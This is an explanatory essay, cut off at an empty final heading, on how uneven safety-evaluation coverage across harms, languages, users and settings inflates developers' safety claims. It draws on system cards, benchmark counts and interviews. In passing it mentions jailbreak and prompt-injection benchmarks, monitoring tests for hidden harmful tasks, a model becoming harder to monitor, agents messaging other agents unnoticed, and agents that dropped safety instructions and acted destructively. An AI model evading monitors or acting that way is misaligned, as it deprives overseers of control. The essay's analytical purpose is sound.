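# How uneven evaluation coverage distorts the safety claims made about AI systems

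## What safety evaluations cover and what safety claims say

An evaluation of an AI system is a systematic test of how the system behaves. A safety evaluation tests for harmful behavior, such as a chatbot explaining how to build a bomb or encouraging someone who talks about suicide. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run many of these tests before they release a model. They publish results and, partly on that basis, tell the public that the model is safe enough to use.

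Safety evaluations cover some harms, languages and groups of people far better than others. Developers often make broader claims than these evaluations support, and a reader who sees only the claim cannot tell which parts rest on evidence.

### How a model gets tested

In open-ended testing, people probe the system without a script. This is called red-teaming when they act as attackers and try to provoke unsafe answers. Other testing follows fixed steps, as Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) describe in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*: testers choose a risk, define a metric for it, measure it, and compare the result with some standard of "safe enough". Weidinger and colleagues stress that this process is never neutral, because someone has to decide what to test.

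Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one underlying model, released with two levels of safeguards) gives a fair idea of the practice. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages and measured the share of answers that did not help with the harm. This was 94.67% through the API, the programming interface on which other companies build products, and 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing safety instructions to every conversation. Anthropic also tested longer conversations. Staff experts described an imaginary user's aims and tactics, an older Claude model played this user, and Anthropic checked whether the tested model behaved properly throughout.

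Many tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, which let anyone compare systems. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five benchmarks to rank 24 models. One, SimpleSafetyTests, consists of 100 blunt requests that a model should refuse. Another, BBQ, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias. A typical item describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who planted the bomb; the right answer is that one can't know.

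Developers do most of this work themselves. Anthropic reports that it ran most of its evaluations in-house; these are first-party evaluations. Third-party evaluations are run by anyone else. The nonprofit METR, for instance, examined the same model's ability to speed up AI research. Governments also run tests, and Kaiyom and colleagues mention results from the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

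Adding more outside evaluators does not necessarily widen coverage. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. It also matters which outsiders test what. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, argue that developers are well placed to test what a model can do, while public authorities and companies that build applications are better placed to see how it affects different users.

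A safety claim is a statement that a system's risk of causing harm is absent, low or acceptable. Anthropic, for example, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its makers' intentions) as "low rather than very low". Comparative statements serve a similar purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points, including that Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The one unfavourable point is that Astra has become harder to monitor. OpenAI also published these points on a separate page, its *Safety Overview*, so some readers will see them without the system card's tables. By contrast, Kaiyom and colleagues state that their benchmark collection cannot designate any model as safe, because it does not cover all risks.

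### Five dimensions of coverage

Coverage is the extent to which tests include the harms, people, languages and settings that a safety claim is about. It can be divided into five dimensions.

The most familiar way to group safety tests is by harm category, a named type of harm, and a list of these categories is called a taxonomy. A good score in one category is weak evidence of a good score in another. For example, in the August 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) system card, GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable answers to 99.7% of difficult prompts about nonviolent crime but to 76.5% of those about gore.

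Coverage can also vary by the people affected, whether they use the system or are its subject. OpenAI first included dedicated tests for users under 18 in that August document. Sol met the teen-specific standard on 98.7% of self-harm prompts but only 80.8% of those about eating disorders. How much such tests matter depends on the safety claim. Anthropic offers claude.ai only to adults, so a claim about that product can leave out teenagers as long as the exclusion is stated.

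The easiest way for a developer to extend an existing test is to translate it into more languages. Anthropic's seven languages are Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, which leaves out people who write in Swahili, for example. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave a small open model 75 harmful prompts in English and got no unsafe answers. The same prompts in five other languages, including Swahili, produced 35 unsafe answers out of 375. Software did both the translating and the grading, so the exact rate is not very reliable.

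Coverage also depends on the form of a model's input and output, which may be text, images, sound or video. In August, OpenAI reported eight harm categories for ordinary prompts but only four for prompts that combine text with an image.

The last dimension is the setting of use. A model may answer one question, hold a long chat, sit inside a product with its own instructions, or work as an agent, taking actions through software tools. Safety results can differ greatly between these settings. On suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reports that 99.3% of the model's answers to single messages through the API were harmless. In long conversations through the API, the model behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of cases (±14 points). On claude.ai, the figure for long conversations was 94%. None of these tests included the extra monitoring that Anthropic applies in production. Quoting only the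 99.3% figure would be accurate but would mislead readers about long conversations. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that static tests cannot capture harms that emerge through sustained exchanges.

A cell is one combination along these dimensions, such as self-harm advice to a teenager, in Hindi, by text, in a long chat. Sixteen policy areas in seven languages make 112 cells, and splitting those by two age groups, two forms of input and three settings makes 1,344. Nobody tests them all or needs to, since many are rare in practice or much like their neighbours. The problem is coverage gaps, which are cells that a safety claim includes but no adequate test covers.

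### Four states of a cell

A cell can lack a published result for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

A behavior may have no test. For example, OpenAI reports that its staff noticed Astra-era agents communicating with other agents that worked for the same user in the same coding tool. None of the measurements in the card captures how prone the agents are to do this, so someone has to build a new test.

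Coverage can also be missing because nobody has run an existing test on the model in question. Filling this kind of gap mostly takes money and time. Kaiyom and colleagues compared prominent models against five established benchmarks in a table, marking where they found no evaluation or only one of an older version of the model. They relied on published reports, so someone may have run some of the missing tests without publishing the results.

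Some results go unreported. Kaiyom and colleagues point out that the UK institute published findings on five models without naming them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes outside researchers who find flaws but tell nobody, or tell only one of the affected companies, because they lack legal protection and a proper channel for reports, neither of which more testing would provide.

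In the final category, a test exists, somebody has run it, and the result is public. A cell can reach this category quickly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced new test sets for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for mental health, and reported baseline results from safety evaluations.

Outside readers cannot distinguish between the three reasons a test result may be missing. Before August 2026, for example, a reader of OpenAI's system cards could not tell whether the company had no dedicated tests for teenagers, had tests but had not run them, or had run them and not published the results.

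A published number does not guarantee that the test was adequate. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected models' answers to one benchmark's prompts and graded them by several benchmarks' rules. About 97% of the answers were unsafe under the benchmark's own rule, but about 12% were unsafe under the strictest definition of harm, which required specific harmful details.

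### How uneven coverage distorts a claim

An invented example shows the mechanics. A developer tests a chatbot with 1,000 prompts.

| Harm | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Self-harm | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Advice to minors | 0 | none observed | unknown |

A chatbot fails 9 of 900 prompts about hateful content (1%) and 10 of 100 prompts about self-harm (10%). That is 19 failures in 1,000 prompts, so the developer announces that the chatbot is 98.1% safe. The arithmetic is right, but the average gives hateful content nine times the weight of self-harm only because the test has nine times as many prompts about it. The failure rate users experience depends on exposure, meaning how often real use falls into each category. It is the sum of each category's failure rate multiplied by its share of use. If use divides equally between the two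 categories, the rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%, nearly three times the 1.9% measured in the test.

Real averages have other forms of the same weakness. Kaiyom and colleagues give each of their five benchmarks equal weight, so the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests count as much as the 58,492 questions of BBQ. This stops the biggest benchmark from dominating the average, but there is no reason to think that real use divides into five equal parts. Outsiders can seldom reweight the results themselves. OpenAI builds its main tests from deliberately hard cases and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

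Advice to minors has no score, and it is easy to assume that the 98.1% covers it. If such advice made up a tenth of all use, with the rest split equally as before, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 5% to about 15%. More testing with the existing prompts would not narrow that range. Gaikwad argues that testers who work within a test set, whether human or automated, cannot detect a harm that was left out of it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 81% of benchmarks test only predefined, known risks. Developers do sometimes warn against reading too much into a clean result. When Astra attacked none of the decoy targets planted in a hacking test, OpenAI wrote that this result did not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real-world settings.

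Scores also affect which failures developers fix. If the developer in the example has time to fix nine failures, fixing either the nine on hateful content or nine on self-harm would raise the headline score to 99.0%. On the equal split, however, the first repair would lower the failure rate in use from 5.5% to 5.0%, while the second would lower it to 1.0%. A team that watches only the headline score has no reason to prefer the second repair or to work on advice to minors.

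Developers do use tests to guide successive improvements to a model, a practice that Weidinger and colleagues call "hill-climbing". When models approach a perfect score, the developer may write harder tests for the same harms, as OpenAI did after its earlier standard tests became relatively saturated. This is sensible and benefits users in the tested cells, but it puts still more work into categories that already had tests. Scores can also rise without any work on safety. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* describes "safetywashing", in which general gains in capability raise benchmark results and pass for progress on safety.

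Uneven coverage also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a rival chatbot takes the same 1,000 prompts and fails 27 on hateful content and one on self-harm. Its headline score of 97.2% is worse than the first chatbot's, but if users raised the two topics equally often, its failure rate would be 2.0%, much lower than the first's 5.5%. Which model is safer depends on who is using it and for what, and there are no results to compare for advice to minors.

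Khan and Hadfield-Menell found a similar shift in real rankings. They used five safety benchmarks to rank 13 open models under different combinations of prompts and scoring rules. All five benchmarks drew their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but those in the middle moved, and one model adapted for finance ranged across nine positions.

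Scores from different companies are even harder to compare. For long conversations about self-harm, Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved well throughout, while OpenAI reports the share of individual replies that broke no rule. A chatbot that gave one bad reply in every ten-reply conversation would score 0% on Anthropic's measure and 90% on OpenAI's.

All four distortions begin with a choice of what to test, and they cause harm when someone claims more than the tests support. The two questions are therefore what determines which cells get tested and what anyone can honestly claim about the untested ones.

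## Counts of benchmarks and of developers' reports

Researchers can learn which harms are rarely tested by sorting a corpus (a body of tests or documents) by a taxonomy and counting what falls into each category. Some count existing benchmarks, and others count what developers report about their models. Their results can seem contradictory. In one count, hardly any tests deal with a model escaping human control or helping to build weapons, while in another, the neglected harms are social ones, such as discrimination, pollution and poor working conditions.

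### Benchmarks by type of risk

In an early count, Google DeepMind (2023) gathered as many evaluations of generative AI as it could find. Of these, 85.6% tested what a model can do, 9.1% examined how people and models interact, and 5.3% examined wider effects on society. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations and described three gaps. Few tests covered anything but text, several ethical and social risks had no tests, and most tests examined a model in isolation from the people and products around it. Traces of the first gap remained in August 2026, when OpenAI reported half as many harm categories for prompts with images as for ordinary prompts.

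*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, sorts 210 safety benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they have evidence of how it comes about. These two criteria form the four-part grid often named after Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary who spoke of "known unknowns".

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test risks people already recognize and understand, using prompts or situations chosen in advance. A typical one runs a fixed list of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Another 33 test risks people anticipate but don't fully understand. GPTFuzz, for instance, automatically varies attack prompts to find new ones that work. Only five cover problems that specialists have documented but safety testers mostly leave out, such as models failing on data unlike their training data. The last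 two look for unforeseen risks. In one, language models wrote new tests, some of which exposed failures nobody had been looking for.

Neglect does not fully explain the 170, because somebody has to think of a harm before writing benchmark items for it. Unforeseen risks are more likely to turn up in open-ended red-teaming or in real use, which a corpus of benchmarks does not include. The boundaries between the groups are also debatable. GPTFuzz looks for new examples of a familiar problem, so another coder might have put it with the 170. The figure of five is more troubling, because researchers already know how to study these problems and could add them to safety tests now.

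Yu and colleagues also found that the designers of only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out. Anyone using the other 138 has to work out the limits alone. This matters most for non-specialists, such as a company choosing a chatbot for its customers. If the designers of a jailbreak benchmark state that it contains only single prompts, the company knows that a good score is no evidence that a model resists attacks spread over many messages.

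### Languages

Coverage of languages is harder to count, because researchers often don't record which language they studied. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, all from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology. English dominated, and its lead was growing. Even other languages with plenty of digital text received minimal attention.

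Researchers who included languages other than English rarely studied one by itself. Yong and colleagues also found that research on English tended not to state clearly which language it studied. Readers may therefore mistake a result about English for one about the model in general.

The size of this gap is uncertain. The reviewers chose papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, so they would have missed, for example, a study of hate speech in Hindi whose abstract contained neither word. They also stopped at 2024 and looked at one family of venues. But the search would have missed papers on English that used other vocabulary too, so the choice of search words alone seems unlikely to explain so large an imbalance.

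The list of languages matters as much as the list of harms. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review that concentrates on African languages, criticizes earlier surveys for putting these languages into a general "low-resource" group, meaning languages with little digital text. If a table had one row for the whole group, a single test in Nepali would fill it, and the table would not show whether Hausa had been tested.

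### Benchmarks for agents

Most of these surveys deal mainly with models that answer prompts. Agents also send emails, run programs and spend money, and researchers have built separate benchmarks for them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) cataloged 40 of these benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, and compared them against a list of ten risks. A benchmark had primary coverage of a risk if testing for that risk was an explicit aim, and secondary coverage if some test cases touched on it. One benchmark could have primary coverage of several risks.

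| Risk | Benchmarks with primary coverage |
|---|---|
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Corrupted memory or stored information | 7 |
| Loss of human control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Hidden instructions in web pages, emails and other data | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Pursuing a goal in ways that break rules or norms | 4 |
| Harm to the physical or digital surroundings | 3 |
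| Unreliable behavior | 0 |

None of the 40 benchmarks has unreliable behavior as its main aim. Unreliable behavior here means that an agent acts on invented information, lets an early mistake spread through a long task, or behaves safely in one situation and unsafely in an equivalent one. Seven benchmarks touch on it without making it their main aim, which counts as secondary coverage. Li and colleagues call unreliability effectively unbenchmarked, but someone who counted both primary and secondary coverage would find that the same 40 benchmarks cover it partially.

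The larger counts also need to be read with care. All nine benchmarks for interacting agents use isolated test environments and give the agents a limited set of tools, and none tests whether one agent's failure can cascade through a group. Memory has the second-highest count in the table, with seven benchmarks, but most of them test attacks, such as planting false information in an agent's records. None tests what happens when an agent shortens its own conversation history to save space and drops a safety instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents lost instructions this way and then took destructive actions.

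The first author assigned the categories after reading each paper. Three AI models then checked them for mistakes, and in 99.1% of cases none suggested a change. Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates reliability, because the models were shown the first author's categories, which may have biased them toward agreeing. A second, independent human coder would have been a better check. Most of the counts are so small that categorizing a few papers differently would change their order.

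### Questions in widely reported benchmarks

Another approach is to count individual questions. In 2025, researchers used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks that major AI companies commonly report. The categories were 13 capabilities and nine tendencies from the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Human experts also labeled a sample of 597 questions, and the model's labels agreed well with theirs. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

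Not one question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. Five concerned autonomy, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 31 concerned hacking. By contrast, 104,640 questions bore on a model's tendency to state falsehoods and 56,249 on discrimination. The researchers also averaged the shares of the six benchmarks, so that the largest would not decide the result. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned falsehoods and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. (A question could belong to more than one category.)

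These figures are much better evidence about the six benchmarks than about safety testing as a whole. Two of the benchmarks make up 89% of the corpus. MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams, supplied 115,700 questions, and BBQ, the test of social bias, supplied 58,492. There is no reason to expect a test of self-replication among exam questions, because a model can show this ability only by doing something, such as copying its files to another computer.

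The categories with many questions are no more reliable than those with none. MMLU accounts for most of the questions about falsehoods only because the researchers counted a wrong exam answer as a false statement, but a model that gets a date wrong hasn't shown a tendency to make things up. Most of the 813 questions classed under misalignment with human intent test knowledge of ethical theories, and a model could answer them all correctly and still ignore its user's wishes.

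The problem gets worse when the researchers combine categories into broad risks. They treat falsehoods and discrimination as components of harmful manipulation, so they count 171,846 questions, or 88.2% of the corpus, toward that risk. Only 642 questions test manipulation, persuasion or deception directly. The two figures support opposite conclusions about whether these six benchmarks cover manipulation well.

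The researchers chose this corpus to test whether the benchmarks that companies cite most often could serve as evidence under the EU's code. For several risks, the benchmarks clearly could not. The researchers also acknowledged that companies commission more specialized tests, often confidential, from organizations such as METR and Apollo Research.

Specialized public tests also existed. RepliBench (2025), one of six loss-of-control benchmarks that Li and colleagues list, contains 86 tasks related to self-replication. SHADE-Arena, from the same year, tests whether an agent can carry out a hidden harmful task while another system monitors it. The 2026 system cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also report results on AI research ability and on monitoring, respectively. The zeros are correct for six general benchmarks but not for testing as a whole.

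### What developers report

A benchmark can exist without any developer using it, so it also helps to count published results. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt. It scores how much information on seven social impacts appears in each of 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders.

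The scores run from 0 to 3. A document got 0 if it reported no evaluation on a topic, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test properly. For environmental and financial costs, naming the type of chip was enough for a 1, because a reader could use it to estimate the cost. Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. Two people independently scored 390 of the items and gave identical scores to 85.4% of them.

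| Topic | Release reports with a score above 0 | Third-party entries |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 8% | 0 |

An entry in the last column is one source's result for one model on one topic, so a single leaderboard can produce dozens of entries. Sensitive content has more entries than all the other topics combined. Part of this may come from the search, because the terms for sensitive content included the broad word "harm". But developers also reported on sensitive content more often than on any other topic, which the search terms for outside papers can't explain.

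At the other extreme, only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) contained anything about working conditions, and Reuel and colleagues found no third-party results on them. Training a model and filtering its output takes many people, some of whom spend their days reading violent or sexual material. Outsiders can test a chatbot for bias by asking it questions, but a better benchmark won't reveal how much its data workers earned if the developer doesn't publish this.

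Overall, first-party results averaged 0.77 and third-party results 2.64. The difference persisted for six of the seven topics in a statistical model that controlled for the type of organization, its location and the year. The seventh topic, working conditions, had nothing to compare. The difference does not necessarily mean that developers describe their tests far more carelessly than outsiders do.

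However, the two averages don't measure the same thing. Every release report received a score on all seven topics, which makes 1,302 scores, and 873 of these were 0 because the developer had reported nothing. An outside source received a score only on topics it covered, so a university team that tested a model only for bias would not get zeros for the other six topics, such as privacy and carbon emissions.

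The quarterly figures imply that release reports averaged about 0.56 across all topics; the published 0.77 seems to include results that developers added later. Counting only the 429 scores above zero raises the average to about 1.7. By this rough correction, developers still provide less detail than outsiders, but the gap is about half as large as the headline figures suggest. The bigger problem is that developers published nothing at release for two-thirds of the combinations of model and topic.

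Scores also varied widely between companies, which the averages don't show. Google averaged 1.30 and Meta 1.18, while xAI, Tencent and SenseTime scored 0 on every topic. Outside testers fill these gaps unevenly because they concentrate on popular models, especially American ones, followed by Chinese ones. Google's models had 127 third-party entries on sensitive content alone, while G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had one across all seven topics.

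Reporting has also become less detailed. The average for release reports fell from 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.69 in the first quarter of 2024 and 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025. The early figures cover only a few models, and some of the fall may reflect new companies that published little. But Reuel and colleagues found declines within companies too. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, OPT and the first two versions of Llama, but only vaguely for its most recent one.

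In the third quarter of 2025 the average rose again, to 0.66, a partial recovery at most. Scores for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, for sensitive content from 0.55 to 1.36, and for privacy from 0 to 0.64. The score for environmental costs, which had been 2.25 three years earlier, fell from 0.27 to 0.18, and the score for working conditions stayed at 0. That quarter included only 11 models, and the researchers stopped collecting data in October 2025, so it's unclear whether the rise lasted.

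### Why the counts disagree

The question count makes catastrophic risks look neglected, while Reuel and colleagues' findings make social harms look neglected. Each result follows largely from what the researchers chose to leave out. The six benchmarks in the question count include a huge test of bias but no specialized test of dangerous abilities. Reuel and colleagues looked at joint evaluations with organizations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, but excluded them because they covered subjects outside the seven topics, such as biological weapons.

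The lists also contain different kinds of items. Discrimination is on both, and a tester can measure it by prompting a model. Carbon emissions and working conditions concern how the model is made and run, so prompting it won't reveal them. A developer could therefore run excellent tests of everything its model does and still get a low score from Reuel and colleagues.

| Topic | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
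|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Sensitive content | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Financial costs | 0.22 | 1.40 |
| Working conditions | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.77 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has a much higher average score than Anthropic. But Anthropic scores higher on each of the first three topics, and DeepSeek's lead comes from its scores on privacy and on environmental and financial costs. The count gives no points for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons. That is reasonable for a count of social impacts, but it means the scores can't be used to judge which company tests its models more thoroughly overall.

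Even when two people agree on which harms belong on a list, they can divide them more or less finely, and a finer division creates more gaps. The 40 agent benchmarks have 49 instances of primary coverage, spread over ten risks. If someone split those risks into 100 narrower ones and each instance counted toward only one of them, at least 51 of the 100 would have no primary coverage, even though the tests were the same. A coarse list can hide gaps. OpenAI's 2026 tests of how its model talks to teenagers about eating disorders filled a real gap, but on the list of seven social impacts they would probably count as more tests of sensitive content, which already had the best coverage. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT don't fit any of the seven topics well.

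The rules for admitting a test to the corpus affect the counts in the same way. Reuel and colleagues kept only peer-reviewed work from their main search for outside papers. This is a sensible quality filter, but it undercounts work on new subjects. If Li and colleagues had applied it to their agent benchmarks, the count for interacting agents would have fallen from nine to two, and the count for loss of control from six to one. Memory would have kept five of its seven benchmarks and ranked first.

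Counting questions instead of benchmarks would also change the result. BBQ, a bias benchmark, is one of the six benchmarks whose questions were counted, but it supplies 30% of the questions. Neither figure measures how much evidence there is about bias, since thousands of similar questions can add very little to the first few hundred.

We can be more confident that a gap is real when researchers using different lists and corpora keep finding it, as they have with the lack of testing under realistic conditions of use. In 2023, fewer than one in ten evaluations covered people interacting with a model, and Rauh and colleagues found the same weakness a year later. Of the 40 agent benchmarks, Li and colleagues count only five that use real tools in a closely realistic environment or live systems. The choice of taxonomy also can't easily explain the imbalance between English and other languages,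 because English is far ahead however the other languages are grouped.

### What a count misses

Reuel and colleagues recorded whether developers reported a test and how fully they described it. They acknowledge that they didn't judge the test's quality, so a full description of a poor test can earn a 3. Even a sound result can mislead if it covers only part of a category. Anthropic could have earned the same score if it had published its good result for single messages about self-harm and left out the much worse one for long conversations.

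A count also doesn't measure how serious the failures were. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail results, so a mildly insulting reply and a working recipe for poison each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and the designers of only 14 of these gave a principled reason for the levels they chose.

Of the 40 agent benchmarks, 24 measure only unsafe actions and not whether the agent does anything useful. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on these 24. A developer could therefore improve its results on them by making its agent refuse more often, and the count of covered risks would stay the same.

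Several benchmarks for related risks don't necessarily give a clear picture either. Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four agent benchmarks, two on hidden instructions, one on harmful requests and one on breaking rules to reach a goal. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and 0 when there is no overall agreement. W was 0.10, well within the range expected by chance. Some disagreement is natural, since a model can be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at spotting a malicious email. But with agreement this low, a buyer can't treat the score from any one of the four as a measure of agent safety in general.

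Private tests are the hardest to account for, because a score of 0 may only mean that the developer hasn't published a result yet. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results about a year and a half later. Information on the environmental impact of Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large took between six months and a year and a half to appear. Many customers had presumably chosen a model by then.

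Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by listing what they didn't test. Under Reuel and colleagues' scoring rules, a developer that stated it had done no evaluation on a topic would get a 0, the same as one that said nothing. They found no document with such a statement.

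## Why researchers and companies test some harms and not others

Developers almost never explain why a test is missing. The most direct evidence about their reasons comes from two small sets of interviews. Reuel and colleagues, who scored the release reports, also talked to ten people at for-profit and nonprofit model developers in September 2025. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, four in industry and one at a university. (A different Li led the count of agent benchmarks.)

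Interviews with fifteen people can show that a motive exists, but not how common it is. Developers outside Europe and North America were much less likely to agree to an interview with Reuel and colleagues, and Li, Tang and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media. Some interviewees described what other companies do, which they may know only secondhand. Publication records and prize terms provide a partial check on the interviewees' accounts.

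### Ease of scoring

A benchmark needs a rule for telling good answers from bad ones, and that rule is much easier to write for some harms than others. Toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language, is among the easiest. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark, relies on Google's Perspective API, which automatically scores text for toxicity. Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that this has become the accepted standard despite its biases. One person Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that developers know more about measuring sensitive content, while other social impacts are "fairly nebulous and hard to measure".

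When software can't score a test, people have to, and they may disagree. One of the five benchmark developers worked on mental health and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. He held group training sessions and several rounds of labeling, which were extremely hard to fit into the experts' schedules. A researcher with less time or money would probably choose an easier subject.

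Disagreement also affects which items stay in a benchmark. Yu and colleagues, cited by Li, Tang and colleagues, found that designers acknowledged uncertainty about how to label items in 94% of the 210 safety benchmarks studied. Designers often responded by leaving out borderline cases, for example by requiring a minimum level of agreement between raters. A self-harm benchmark built this way might keep a direct request for a suicide method but drop a teenager's joke about not being around next year, and still count as covering self-harm.

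Another of the five argued that a benchmark should capture the whole range of opinion, because people in different parts of the world recognize different stereotypes. This would make contested harms easier to include, but would make the results harder to turn into a single score for ranking models.

Ease of scoring doesn't fully explain which harms developers report on. They report on bias less often than on sensitive content, even though the bias benchmark BBQ uses multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score.

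### Reputation and revenue

One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that tests often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another explained that companies concentrate on toxicity because they worry about their reputations and because corporate risk management already covers toxic output. Bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation.

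Researchers and companies may test for toxicity more than bias partly because toxicity is easier to see. People can share a screenshot of a single abusive reply, but bias often becomes clear only when someone compares many replies, for instance to check whether a model rates the same job application lower under a different name.

Politics also affects which harms get tested. The interviewee who listed the three reasons for running tests said bias was not a priority, and added, "Given the current political climate [...] it's something we downplay." This is one person's account, and it doesn't fit the whole industry. The average score for bias in release reports rose sharply in the same quarter as the interviews, although that average covers only 11 models.

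Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, examined 134 public benchmark suites and found that 13 explicitly targeted bias or fairness and only four targeted toxicity. If companies chose tests by availability alone, they would probably test for bias more than for toxicity. This suggests that demand from companies matters more here than the supply of tests, though the comparison is rough because broader safety suites may also test for toxicity and one good test can serve every developer.

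Companies may not use the public benchmarks. The industry developers whom Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed said they based real decisions on internal evaluations, which drew on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback. One described these evaluations as constantly adapting. Internal tests can therefore pick up a new problem sooner than a published benchmark can. However, logs and feedback come from people who use the product. If an employer uses a chatbot to screen job applications, the employer can complain about slow answers, but the rejected applicants have no way to report that the chatbot treated them unfairly.

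Commercial pressure also affects public benchmarks. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 studies and concluded that competition often leads developers to put record scores ahead of broader social concerns. They deliberately collected studies that criticize benchmarks, so their review is good evidence that many researchers share this worry but weaker evidence of how often it is justified.

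### Credit for new benchmarks, little for upkeep

A researcher who publishes a benchmark gets a paper out of it, and perhaps citations and prestige. Updating the benchmark two years later brings much less. Of the five developers whom Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed, only one regularly updated his. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and did not plan to, mainly because the work would take too much time and money for too little reward.

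They also rarely learned whether anyone used their work. One put his benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether other developers had adopted it. He had meant to keep improving it but lost the incentive. The mental health researcher would have needed new data for an update, and such data were hard to get.

The one who did make updates gives each dataset an expected expiration date. He argues that once he publishes a prompt, developers will pick it up in their data collection and new models will learn to handle it. Harms also change, and he mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy. A medical misinformation benchmark finished before these drugs became popular would contain nothing about them, but a count of benchmarks would still record medical misinformation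 as covered.

A benchmark can stop working even if its questions remain relevant. Branford and Kraft note that the Perspective API is due to close, so anyone who wants to keep using RealToxicityPrompts will need another way to score the answers. The new scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

Many benchmarks never become established. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision and found that only 51% had results from three or more points in time. The true share is probably higher, because the database used contained only about a third of record-setting results. But the finding fits what the interviewees said, so creating a benchmark for a neglected harm may do little to get developers to test for it.

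### Reuse of existing data

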